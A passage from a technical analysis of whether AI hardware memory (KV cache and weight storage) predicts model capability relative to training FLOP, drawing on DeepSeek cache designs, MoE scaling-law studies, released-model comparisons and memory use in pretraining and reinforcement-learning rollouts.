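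Together, these experiments are the best evidence that adding memory can make AI more capable. On a single machine, more memory gives more accurate answers when it is used first for a larger model and then for longer reasoning. But the experiments used small amounts of memory. The 32-billion-parameter model in 16 bits, with 16 samples of 30,000 tokens each, needs about 178 GB, roughly what one B200 holds. A company with 10,000 B200s is far outside that range. The results are therefore more relevant to phones, desktop computers and small servers than to the national totals that matter for export rules.

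They also depend on how the model uses its cache. Sadhukhan and colleagues tested sparse attention, in which each new token uses only the most relevant earlier tokens. With ideal selection, it raised the share of AIME problems solved by up to 60 percentage points at low budgets and by about 5 at high ones. A practical version that selects whole blocks of text gained up to 45 points and matched the accuracy of full attention with 8.6 times fewer resources. The small models, which had looked inefficient, became competitive again.

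Sparse attention of this kind reduces how much of the cache is read, but not how much is stored. As Qiang and colleagues point out, the system has to keep the whole cache because any token might become relevant later. Deleting tokens from the cache reduces both reading and storage. Kim and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B lost almost no accuracy when it kept only 8,000 tokens' worth of cache. But Singh warns that deletion can fail abruptly when the answer depends on one detail in the middle of a long text, since that detail may be gone.

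### Many caches for one problem

The case for memory as a measure of ability is stronger when one problem needs many caches. Kim and colleagues found that a majority vote among several samples was a good use of memory only for models above the 4.2 GB threshold. For those models, the best number of samples rose with the memory budget. Sixteen samples of 30,000 tokens each from Qwen3-32B take 117 GB of cache, compared with 33 GB for the model's weights in 8 bits. V3 has a smaller cache, so sixteen such samples take 34 GB, or 5% of the size of its weights.

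Several attempts at the same problem can also share the cache for their common opening text. In Singh's example, eight requests to Llama-3-70B are each 128,000 tokens long and have the same first 96,000 tokens. Storing the cache for those tokens once reduces the total from 336 GB to 115 GB.

Teams of agents work in a similar way, except that their members divide up the task and exchange messages. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on the model that DeepSeek released in September, describes a test of such teams. A lead agent handed out work to teammates, who started with either no history or a copy of the lead's. The teams worked on two sets of long software tasks under a time limit.

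| Task set | Time limit | One agent | Team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProgramBench, runs scoring at least 95% | 1 hour | 12.8% | 13.6% |
| ProgramBench, runs scoring at least 95% | 8 hours | 20.4% | 30.0% |
| FrontierSWE v2, average score | 1 hour | 10.5% | 13.5% |
| FrontierSWE v2, average score | 20 hours | 28.2% | 32.9% |

Teams of agents did better than single agents at every time limit. DeepSeek calls the results preliminary, and it compared only the best set-ups it had seen of each kind. It also limited time but not tokens, so the teams may have done better because they used more tokens. That would still help an operator with a deadline. A single agent can't write faster than its hardware allows, so the only way to use more tokens before the deadline is to have several agents write at once, each with its own cache.

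This takes little memory, though. V4.1-Flash stores 890 bytes of cache per token, so twenty teammates with a million tokens each would need about 18 GB, a tenth of one B200's memory. With Llama-3-70B's cache, the same team would need 6.6 TB, if that model could handle such long texts.

### How the ratio has changed since V3

DeepSeek has cut the cache per token with each generation. The figures for the V4 models are estimates based on the ratios DeepSeek reports for long texts. The last column is for a chain of 86,100 tokens, the average length of V4.1-Flash's answers on MathArena Apex, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

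| Model | Cache per token (bytes) | One million tokens (GB) | One 86,100-token chain (GB) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V1 | 389,000 | 389 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70,272 | 70 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | about 5,100 | 5.1 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 3,600 | 3.6 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 | 0.89 | 0.08 |

*DeepSeek-V4* describes two kinds of attention layer that alternate through the model. One kind merges each short run of tokens into a single cache record. A small search component, the indexer, scores these records against the current query, and attention uses only the highest-scoring ones. The other kind merges much longer runs and uses all the records. Both also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, because nearby words usually matter most.

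V4.1-Flash goes further by letting layers share records. Of its 40 layers, 38 look back over the whole text, but between them they keep only four caches. Three of these hold one record for every two tokens, and the fourth holds one for every token. A record has 512 numbers in a 4-bit format, which take 288 bytes with their scaling factors, and a 68-byte key for the indexer. That reproduces DeepSeek's figure:

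(3 × ½ + 1) × (288 + 68) = 890 bytes per token

V3 stores 61 records of 1,152 bytes for each token. V4.1-Flash also keeps the latest 128 tokens for every layer, which adds about 2.6 MB per text, however long the text is. The service in the earlier example, with 75,000 answers of up to 30,000 tokens in progress, needs 79 TB with V3's cache and about 1.2 TB with V4.1-Flash's.

The amount of data read per token has fallen even more than the amount stored. At a million tokens, each new token reads 170 MB of indexer keys and a few more megabytes of records that the layers then select, which is roughly a fifth of the stored cache. The arithmetic per token rises by only a quarter as the text grows from 4,000 to a million tokens. Sadhukhan and colleagues had argued that MLA alone wouldn't make long reasoning practical but sparse attention would, and DeepSeek's later designs use sparse attention.

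Developers can also compress a model's cache after training. Qiang and colleagues reduced memory use by a factor of three on several open models, with an average accuracy loss of 1.76%. Memory per token therefore depends partly on how the operator sets up the server.

Reasoning lengths vary just as much. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash to follow an effort setting from 1 to 100 by penalizing long answers more heavily at low settings. Raising the setting from 25 to 100 lengthened the average answer on AIME 2026 from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens. On MathArena Apex, the average grew from 29,100 to 86,100 tokens, and accuracy rose from 25.3% to 65.6%.

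Those extra 57,000 tokens take up 51 MB of cache. They would take up 4 GB with V3's attention and 29 GB with Llama 3.1 405B's. A gain of 40 percentage points on some of the hardest problems in the test suite thus needs less than a thousandth of the memory in one B200. However, an answer three times as long occupies the chip for at least three times as long.

The benefit of longer output is no more stable than the memory it requires. The same change of setting at least doubled the length of answers on GPQA-Diamond and raised the score by 1.3 points. On long agent tasks, the last step up to 100 made the runs 1.6 to 1.8 times as long with very little improvement. Longer reasoning can also make up for having fewer parameters on some tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Flash, with less than a fifth of V4-Pro's parameters, gets comparable results on reasoning problems when given more reasoning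 tokens, though it knows fewer facts.

### Caches outside HBM

Coding agents send many requests, each repeating the whole history and adding a little to it. In AgentX, the million-token benchmark from Quilici and colleagues, servers find more than 95% of the text already in their caches.

The caches can be moved out of HBM while an agent waits for a program to finish or a person to reply. DeepSeek keeps the main caches of V4.1-Flash on solid-state drives for at least 72 hours. It now keeps the uncompressed recent tokens, which took up almost half the space in V4's stored caches, in ordinary memory for a few minutes instead. If they are gone when a user returns, the server reprocesses the last 128 tokens to get a close approximation.

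Loading a cache is much faster than recomputing it. For a text of 128,000 tokens in Llama-3-70B, Singh estimates that a B200 would take 25 seconds to recompute the cache and 0.66 seconds to load it over a standard PCIe link. That link is 125 times slower than the chip's HBM, so the cache must be back in HBM before the model starts generating text. A million-token cache from V4.1-Flash would load in about 14 milliseconds.

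HBM then only needs to hold the sessions that are generating text at a given moment. The same model also has 196 billion parameters in lookup tables that the server can keep in ordinary memory. The words in the text alone determine which entries the chip will need, so the server can fetch them in advance.

### A test with the cache capped

The direct way to test whether cache memory limits ability is to restrict it and measure accuracy. An experimenter could load an open model's weights into HBM, then allow 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 GB of cache per problem, running one problem at a time with a fixed deadline. The model could use this memory for one long chain of reasoning, many samples or a team of agents, whichever works best. Running the test on both Llama 3.1 405B and V4.1-Flash would show how much the result depends on attention design. MathArena Apex and ProgramBench would be suitable benchmarks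 because extra effort clearly helps on both.

Memory would be a fair guide to ability even for large clusters if accuracy were still rising between 100 and 1,000 GB per problem. If accuracy levelled off at a few gigabytes, nearly all the cache memory in a data centre would go to serving more users. The results for V4.1-Flash suggest that accuracy levels off early for single chains of reasoning. They are much weaker evidence about teams of agents, since DeepSeek doesn't report how many agents took part or how much text each one held.

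Operators could answer the remaining questions from their own logs. DeepSeek's production figures from February 2025 give the average length of text and the number of tokens served, but don't separate one user's long reasoning from many users' short questions. A breakdown by tokens per answer, attempts per question and peak cache size would separate them for one company. Anyone applying that breakdown to another company's hardware would also need to know which model was running there, because a token takes 580 times as much cache in Llama 3.1 405B as in V4.1-Flash.

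## Whether memory predicts ability at equal training FLOP

Cache memory is hard to interpret because it rises with both the length of reasoning and the number of users. Weight memory is easier to test because a lab can train several models with the same FLOP but different numbers of stored parameters, and see whether the larger ones are better. Several groups have done this since 2024, nearly always with models far smaller than DeepSeek-V3.

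### Stored parameters and pretraining loss

In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) at Apple trained MoE models under several fixed training FLOP budgets, varying the total parameters and the sparsity, which is the fraction of experts not used for each token. At every budget, sparser models could reach a lower pretraining loss. As sparsity rose, the best model had more total parameters but fewer active ones, so it used fewer FLOPs per token and could be trained on more text within the same budget.

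But at any given sparsity there was a best total size, and larger models were trained on too little text to make use of their extra parameters.

Amazon researchers later found the same trends with larger models. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, trained models with 104 million to 2.7 billion active parameters and up to 79 billion in total. At equal training FLOP, the loss kept falling as the inactive share of parameters rose from 50% to 98%. They fitted this formula to their results:

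loss = 8.46/N^0.105 + 88.3/D^0.207 + 0.183/(1 − S)^0.125 + 0.712/((1 − S)^0.557 × N^0.170 × G^0.951) + 0.313

N is total parameters, D is training tokens, S is the inactive share, and G is the number of experts that would add up to one full-size feed-forward block. Raising N lowers the first term by more than raising S increases the two terms that contain it.

The formula estimates roughly how much training a given increase in memory can replace. For example, models with 1 billion active parameters, 20 billion training tokens and G = 4 each use 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP in training.

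| Total parameters (billions) | Predicted loss | Extra training text with the same effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.07 | none |
| 10 | 1.98 | 2.0 times as much |
| 20 | 1.95 | 2.6 times as much |
| 50 | 1.93 | 3.2 times as much |

Five times the weight memory is worth about as much as doubling the training text, and 25 times the memory is worth a little over three times the text. So weight memory does predict loss at equal training FLOP, but with steeply diminishing returns. (Several of the coefficients are individually uncertain, though the whole formula predicted the loss of the largest models, which the fit left out, to within about 0.008.)

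The result holds at equal training FLOP but not at equal training time on a real cluster. Sarkar and colleagues calculate that with five days of training on four B200 servers, the best model is less sparse than the sparsest they considered and has a loss 0.031 lower, because chips run extremely sparse models less efficiently.

*Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that loss was almost flat when total parameters were 18 to 25 times active parameters, in over 670 models trained with 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. This seems to conflict with the earlier results, but all the models in the main search used 8 of 288 experts. The search changed the ratio by moving parameters between the experts and the rest of the model, so a higher ratio also meant a smaller share for attention and dense layers. The result is therefore about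 how to divide up a model, and it doesn't show that adding experts stops helping at a ratio of 25.

Unlike the two studies above, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, compared a sparse model with a good dense one at a useful size. After training over 300 models at Ant Group, they predicted that a model using about 3% of its experts would need a seventh of the compute of an equally good dense model. They then trained such a sparse model, with 17.5 billion total parameters and 0.85 billion active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model had slightly lower loss and slightly better benchmark scores.

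The sparse model used about a seventh of the dense model's training FLOP (5.1 × 10²¹ against 3.7 × 10²²), but its weights take almost three times as much memory. Neither ratio correctly predicts the models' relative ability, though the memory ratio is closer. Tian and colleagues conclude that neither total nor active parameter count reliably predicts performance on its own. Their two models also give a measured value of about 7 for q, the quality factor that the AMD study put at 5.

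Whether this advantage grows with scale matters because frontier models use thousands of times more FLOP than most of these experiments. An influential 2022 study found that sparse models were more efficient only up to a certain size, but it trained every model on the same amount of text. Later work that also varied the amount of text suggests that the advantage persists at larger scales. Tian and colleagues find that the compute advantage grows as a power of the training budget, and Abnar and colleagues see no weakening at larger budgets. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), based on 446 experiments at Tencent, finds that the best active share shrinks as total parameters grow. Moonshot AI also reported gains from higher sparsity at a fixed active size when it designed Kimi K2, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language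 Models*.

*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) examines theoretically when extra experts change a scaling law's constants but not its exponents. If only the constants change, loss still falls at the same rate as compute increases, and the advantage from sparsity doesn't grow. Ant Group's measurements suggest that it does grow, but they cover only budgets far below the frontier.

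### Equal memory and equal FLOP

Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, tested whether total parameters and training FLOP together determine a model's quality. They fitted a scaling law to more than 280 runs with up to 5 billion total parameters, then trained a dense model and two MoE models. All three had 1.1 billion total parameters and the same training FLOP. One MoE model had two experts per layer and the other had four, with one expert active for each token.

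Both MoE models reached a lower loss than the dense one, even though they used only part of their parameters on each token. They made up for this by training on more text, which was possible with the same training FLOP because the model with four experts needs 61% fewer operations per token. They also took up no more memory than the dense model, contrary to the usual view that sparse models save arithmetic but waste memory, and their caches are smaller.

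The advantage depends on how tight the memory limit is. Ludziejewski and colleagues use their scaling law to calculate the best number of experts per layer (one means a dense model) for three amounts of memory, assuming 16-bit weights and a cache of 16,000 tokens.

| Training FLOP | 24 GB | 80 GB | 640 GB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²¹ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10²² | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
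| 10²³ | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ | 1 | 1 | 16 |

A developer with plenty of compute but little memory does best with a dense model, because it uses every stored parameter on every token. The bottom row is a long extrapolation, since their largest models, with 2.7 billion active parameters, would need over 60 trillion tokens to use 10²⁴ FLOP. Abnar and colleagues find the same pattern at smaller budgets. With a cap on total parameters, the best sparsity rises with model size and falls with training compute.

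Weight memory and training FLOP aren't enough to tell which of the three 1.1-billion-parameter models was best without knowing how each used its parameters. A gigabyte of weights in an MoE model therefore can't be compared directly with a gigabyte in a dense one.

### Remembering facts and solving problems

Loss averages over everything a model predicts, and extra experts don't improve every ability equally. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) proposed that memorization depends on total parameters, while reasoning depends mostly on active ones.

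"Mixture of Parrots" begins with a proof about deciding whether a graph has a two-step path between two given points. In a one-layer transformer, attention has to collect the relevant connections and pass them to the experts as a vector. If the vector is too short to carry the information, no number of experts can recover what is missing, whereas a somewhat wider dense model can solve the problem. Adding experts does help with memorizing arbitrary examples, because the router can send different examples to different experts and each needs to remember only its share.

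The proof covers a single-layer model that answers immediately, so it has little direct bearing on deep models that write out their reasoning. Jelassi and colleagues therefore trained small 12-layer models on two artificial tasks. In one, models memorized a phone book of invented names and numbers. The largest book a model could learn depended on its total parameters, and an MoE model with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many. In the other, models had to find the shortest path through a graph of 50 points. Adding experts helped little on this task, and accuracy rose with active parameters.

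Models trained on ordinary text showed a similar split. The researchers trained dense and MoE models on about 65 billion tokens and compared them at equal total parameters. The MoE models did about as well as the dense models on factual questions, with much less computation, but the dense models did better on mathematics and common sense. Because the dense models used far more training FLOP, this comparison doesn't show what happens at equal FLOP.

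*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) compares models at equal training FLOP. The models had 8 to 256 experts per layer, of which 2 to 16 were active, and all were trained on the same 125 billion tokens. Models with the same number of active parameters therefore used the same training FLOP and differed only in how many parameters they stored.

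Pretraining loss fell steadily as the number of experts grew, as did errors on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and HellaSwag, in which models choose a plausible ending for a short passage. But accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell. Two programming tests showed the same reversal in a separate set of models trained mostly on Python code. This reversal appeared mainly in models with many active parameters. Among the smallest models, sparser ones still did better.

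Nakamura and colleagues tested whether more training or more attempts would help models that reason poorly when they answer directly. They gave the models reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems and, separately, took a majority vote over 128 answers from each model. Scores rose throughout, but the decline at high sparsity remained. Abnar and colleagues had been more optimistic, because writing out the steps helped their MoE models more than dense ones with similar active size. Both results can be true, since Abnar and colleagues compared sparse models with dense ones, while Nakamura and colleagues compared sparse models with even sparser ones.

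Nakamura and colleagues favour a shortage of training text as the explanation. Reasoning scores peaked at about 20 training tokens per stored parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for 125 billion tokens. In larger models, each expert gets too few examples to learn a general method, though it can still store facts. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) looked for a similar difference between knowledge and code. According to Nakamura and colleagues' summary, it found that knowledge needs capacity and code needs data.

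If they are right, the decline isn't a fixed property of sparse models, and a developer with enough text can avoid it. They say larger training sets could shift the best point towards sparser models. Results from Meta support this. In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026) trained models with up to 16 times as many experts as each token uses. At equal training FLOP, the sparser models did better both on reasoning and overall. With 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, an MoE model with 0.3 billion active parameters beat a dense model with 1 billion on both measures. By the usual formula, that MoE model was trained on about 280 billion tokens, or over 200 for each of its 1.3 billion stored parameters.

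DeepSeek's large models are close to the peak, with 22 training tokens per stored parameter for V3 and 21 for V4-Pro. It is unknown whether the peak stays near 20 for models a hundred times larger than those in the experiment.

The Meta study also found a way to improve reasoning without storing more weights. A looped model passes each token through the same middle layers several times, which adds arithmetic but no weights. Chen and colleagues trained a looped MoE model with 1.3 billion parameters and an ordinary one with 2.9 billion, using about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP for each.

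| Test | Ordinary, 2.9 billion | Looped, 1.3 billion, four passes | Looped, 1.3 billion, one pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 42.9 | 41.5 | 10.5 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 29.8 | 31.5 | 18.6 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 39.8 | 27.1 | 18.2 |
| Average of 14 tests | 50.2 | 46.7 | 36.6 |

With four passes, the looped model scores as well on reasoning as a model with more than twice the weight memory, but far lower on factual knowledge. It also does about 1.5 times as much arithmetic per token at inference. The last two columns are for the same weights, so they have the same weight memory and training FLOP, yet the mathematics score quadruples. Some of the memory saving may disappear in use, because extra passes can enlarge the cache, which the study doesn't count.

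Theory, artificial tasks and benchmarks provide strong, consistent evidence that stored parameters help with facts. The evidence for reasoning is mixed, and the outcome seems to depend on the amount of training text. The categories are also rough, since Nakamura and colleagues treat HellaSwag as a memorization test, while Jelassi and colleagues put it among the commonsense tasks on which dense models did better.

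### Comparing released models

The controlled experiments stop at a few billion active parameters. Some developers of much larger open models publish both sizes and the number of training tokens, so both proxies can be compared with the models' scores. The table uses AIME 2024 for mathematics, GPQA-Diamond for science, and SimpleQA for short factual questions. The scores are percentages from DeepSeek's and Moonshot AI's technical reports.

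| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Pretraining FLOP | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | SimpleQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 23.3 | 51.1 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3, reasoning off | 235 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 40.1 | 62.9 | 13.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 671 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 39.2 | 59.1 | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 | 671 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 59.4 | 68.4 | 27.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 79.8 | 71.5 | 30.1 |
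| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 72.6 | 62.1 | not reported |
| Kimi K2 | 1,040 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 69.6 | 75.1 | 31.0 |

Models with more total parameters score higher on SimpleQA, without exception. Pretraining FLOP predicts the scores poorly, because it would put Llama far ahead of every other model. The link between scores and total parameters matches the experiments on memorization.

Qwen3, the March version of V3 and K2 come closest to an equal-FLOP test at large scale. K2 stores 4.4 times as many parameters as Qwen3, used less pretraining FLOP, and scores higher on all three tests, with V3 in between. This is some evidence for using memory as a proxy. K2 was trained on only about 15 tokens per stored parameter, below the supposed peak at 20, and its mathematics score doesn't seem to have suffered. However, three different companies made these models in different months, using different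 data and methods, and any of those differences could explain the order of the scores.

The versions of V3 show how large such differences can be. R1 has the same architecture, size and pretraining as V3 but scores twice as high on AIME, a gap of 40 points, compared with 30 between Qwen3 and K2. V3's March update alone gained 20 points. Counting all training FLOP instead of only pretraining would explain little of the gap, because DeepSeek put R1's extra training at about 147,000 GPU-hours, around 5% of what V3 had taken. R1 differs from V3 in its later training and the length of its answers, neither of which affects weight memory. R1 gained only 5 points on SimpleQA, which requires less reasoning.

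DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate R1. Its pretraining FLOP is within about 6% of R1's, but its weights take up a twentieth of the memory. It scores 7 points lower than R1 in mathematics and 9 points lower in science, which is a small loss for so much less memory. However, it learned from about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek prepared largely with R1, so DeepSeek had to build and run the large model first.

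### How quickly both proxies go out of date

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites a rate of algorithmic progress that halves the training FLOP needed for a given ability every nine months, or cuts it by a factor of 2.5 each year. Progress can be much faster in individual cases. Five months after Llama 3.1 405B was released, V3 outscored it with less than a tenth of the pretraining FLOP, whereas the nine-month rate would predict a need for about two thirds.

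Much of that gap probably comes from sparsity. If an MoE model needs about a seventh of the compute of an equally good dense model, as in the Ant Group test, and other methods improved efficiency by a factor of 1.5 in those five months, the combined saving is about tenfold. Sparsity lowers training FLOP while raising memory, so it makes FLOP a worse proxy for ability and makes memory look like a better one.

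Other improvements reduce both the memory and the training FLOP needed for a given ability. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 tracked the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In 2022 it was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, and in 2024 it was Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion. Weight memory at a given precision fell 142-fold. Published token counts imply that PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and Phi-3-mini about 7.5 × 10²², a 34-fold fall. In this example, memory fell faster than training FLOP, by nearly 12-fold a year compared with nearly 6-fold.

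Developers now train small models on far more text than they used to. PaLM had fewer than two training tokens per parameter, and Phi-3-mini had almost 900. Training on more text takes more FLOP but no more memory for weights, and a small model is cheaper to serve. Phi-3-mini is an extreme case, because Microsoft trained it partly on text written by larger models, and that kind of training suits MMLU. A single exam threshold is also a weak measure of general ability.

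Small models have caught up with large ones more on some tasks than on others. The smallest model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1 has 1.5 billion parameters and scores 28.9% on AIME 2024, above the 23.3% of Llama 3.1 405B, which is 270 times its size. On GPQA-Diamond, which needs more knowledge, it scores 33.8%, below Llama's 51.1%. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a single gaming card with 32 GB of memory could run open models as good as the best models in the world six to twelve months earlier.

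A regulator could lower a memory threshold each year, as others have proposed for FLOP, but the rate would be hard to choose. The threshold might have to fall tenfold a year or more for mathematics, but should probably fall much more slowly for factual knowledge, so no single threshold can suit both.

### What a fair comparison would need

A table of seven models can suggest a pattern but can't measure one. A proper comparison would collect every model with published figures and estimate something like

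score = constant + b × log(training FLOP) + c × log(total parameters) + d × release date + developer effect

If c stayed clearly above zero, memory would help predict ability beyond what training FLOP predicts. A stricter test would be to fit the equation to models from one year and predict the scores of the next year's models, using memory alone, FLOP alone, and both together.

Memory and training FLOP are hard to separate in older data. When developers train dense models on a fixed number of tokens per parameter, training FLOP rises with the square of the parameter count, so each can be calculated from the other. MoE models and small models trained on many more tokens per parameter don't follow this relationship, so most of the useful evidence would come from them.

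Each model should be tested with the same token budget, since changing the effort setting alone moved DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score by 40 points on one mathematics test. Factual knowledge and reasoning should be scored separately, because an average could hide a strong effect of memory on one and no effect on the other. Training FLOP should include reinforcement learning and, for models trained to imitate a teacher model, some share of the teacher's compute. It isn't obvious how large that share should be, because one teacher can train any number of students.

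The small number of models is also a problem. Wan and colleagues point out that the best-known dense scaling law used over 400 training runs, all in one lab with one method, to fit five coefficients. Far fewer large open models have published figures, and they come in families, so R1, both versions of V3 and the models that imitate R1 aren't independent cases.

The models that matter most would be missing, because the developers of the leading closed models mostly don't publish their total parameters, active parameters or training FLOP. Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but that is only an upper limit, and the statement doesn't include the models' sizes. Analysts would have to fit the equation to open models and assume that it holds for closed ones, whose developers may use different methods and better data. To apply it to a particular closed model,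 they would still need that model's unpublished figures.

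## How far frontier training depends on memory

In reinforcement learning, a model has to write large numbers of answers to learn from, and writing them uses the same chips and software as serving customers. This conflicts with the deployment view, which assumes that training and serving need different hardware, so that memory bought for serving adds users without improving the model. Pretraining mostly fits that assumption.

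### Memory in three pretraining runs

During training, a cluster has to store several numbers for each parameter. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the formats that DeepSeek used:

- 1 byte for the 8-bit weight used in most multiplications;
- 4 bytes for a more precise master copy of the weight;
- 4 bytes for the gradient (the correction from the backward pass);
- 4 bytes for the optimizer's two running averages, at 2 bytes each.

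That makes 13 bytes per parameter, or about 8.7 TB for V3's 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s with 80 GB each, a total of 164 TB. One copy of everything on the list would fill about 5% of the cluster's memory.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on many more chips, up to 16,384 H100s with 1,311 TB of memory in total, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A third case is Beam, an MoE model that the AI company Reflection released in November 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam has 501 billion parameters (23.4 billion active), and Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens using 6,144 NVIDIA GB300s.

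The table assumes 18 bytes per parameter for Llama and Beam, the usual amount when each weight is stored in 16 bits and every other value in 32. It also assumes that the GB300 has the same 268 GB of usable memory as the B300.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Beam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Chips | 2,048 | 16,384 | 6,144 |
| Memory in the cluster (TB) | 164 | 1,311 | about 1,650 |
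| One copy of the training state (TB) | 8.7 | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| Days of pretraining | 54 | about 67 | 22 |

Llama's cluster had eight times as much memory as V3's, even though Llama has fewer parameters and a smaller training state. Its pretraining took 11.5 times as much arithmetic. Meta covered that difference with eight times as many chips, about 16% more arithmetic per second from each chip, and a run about a quarter longer (an estimated 67 days at the speed Meta reports for the full cluster). Cluster memory scaled with the number of chips, which depended on the amount of arithmetic and the time available.

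Beam's training compute is harder to estimate from either hardware count. Its pretraining used almost exactly as many operations as V3's, on a cluster with ten times the memory and nearly seven times the peak 16-bit arithmetic rate, so either count would suggest that Beam took far more training. Reflection finished in less than half the time V3 took, but its chips averaged only 18% of their peak rate while training, and interruptions took up nearly a quarter of the run.

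Real clusters store more than one copy of the training state. DeepSeek divided V3's layers into 16 stages and spread each stage's experts over 64 chips. But every chip in a stage kept its own copy of the attention weights, and DeepSeek's scheduling method needed two copies of all the parameters. That layout implies roughly 20 GB per chip, or a quarter of the cluster's memory.

The memory each chip needs also depends heavily on how training is laid out across the chips. In *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models*, Zhang and Su (2025) calculate memory use for V3 with 16-bit weights on a hypothetical 1,024-chip arrangement. The most heavily loaded chips need about 82 GB each if they keep duplicate gradients and optimizer averages, which is too much for an H800, but less than 10 GB if the software splits everything across the cluster. These figures exclude the intermediate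 results of the forward pass, communication buffers of 0.8 to 2 GB per chip, and the 5% to 30% of allocated memory typically lost to fragmentation.

Spare memory has some value in pretraining because it lets the chips keep intermediate results instead of recomputing them. Recomputing all of them repeats the forward pass, which adds two operations per weight to the usual six, so extra memory can at most avoid a one-third increase in arithmetic. Meta and Reflection both had enough memory to avoid this recomputation in ordinary pretraining.

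For a model of V3's size, training time becomes a problem on small clusters long before memory does. V3's training state would have fit on a smaller cluster of 128 H800s, with about 12 GB to spare on each chip, if it were split perfectly. But pretraining took 2.66 million chip-hours, or 2.4 years on 128 chips.

### The reinforcement-learning loop

Reinforcement learning has a different pattern of work. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a typical system with three parts: an inference service that writes rollouts, a trainer that updates the weights, and an orchestrator that passes data between them. One round goes as follows:

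1. The orchestrator sends problems to the inference chips, which write several rollouts for each problem.
2. A checker scores each rollout, for example by running tests on a program or comparing a final answer with the correct one. Some developers also use a second model as a judge.
3. The software compares each score with the others for the same problem. Rollouts that did better than average will become more likely, and the rest less likely.
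4. The training chips run forward and backward passes over the rollouts and update the weights.
5. The inference chips load the new weights, and the loop starts again.

Pretraining can draw on a fixed collection of text, but in reinforcement learning the model has to keep generating new text, because answers from an older version become less useful as the weights change. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports using 1,568 problems with 16 rollouts each in a single round, for a total of about 25,000 rollouts and 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens.

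Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes six. If chips did both equally efficiently, rollouts would take a quarter of the chip time. In practice they take much more because the model generates them by decoding, and *SortedRL* (2026) identifies limited HBM bandwidth as the main constraint on rollout speed, as it is in ordinary serving.

### How much of the loop goes to rollouts

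Studies that time each stage find that answer generation's share of the time is largest when answers are long. *History Rhymes* (2025) measured this share at 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model when answers could reach 16,000 tokens, and at over 95% for limits of 32,000 or more. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports 49% to 58% for Qwen3-32B. It attributes the lower figure to shorter answers, like those in everyday production use, and finds that the share rises as answers lengthen.

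Other developers report how they divided their chips between inference and training. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe two fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI. For the larger model, they used 20 servers for inference and 8 for training. They estimate that inference used about five times as much compute as training, a higher ratio than that of the servers, presumably because the training chips were idle part of the time while waiting for rollouts. For the smaller model, inference used 14 times as much compute as training. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) used three inference servers for each training server, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes 16 inference chips and 8 training chips. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) and the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) also describe separate groups of chips for inference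 and training, and for Mellum2 the inference group was larger.

| System | What the share measures | Rollouts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *History Rhymes*, up to 16,000 tokens | Time | 84–91% |
| *SortedRL*, up to 16,000 tokens | Computing resources | up to 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, shorter answers | Time | 49–58% |
| Beam | Chips | 80–84% |
| *FlashNext-RL* | Chips | 75% |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | Chips | 71% |
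| Instella-MoE | Chips | 67% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Cost | 44% |

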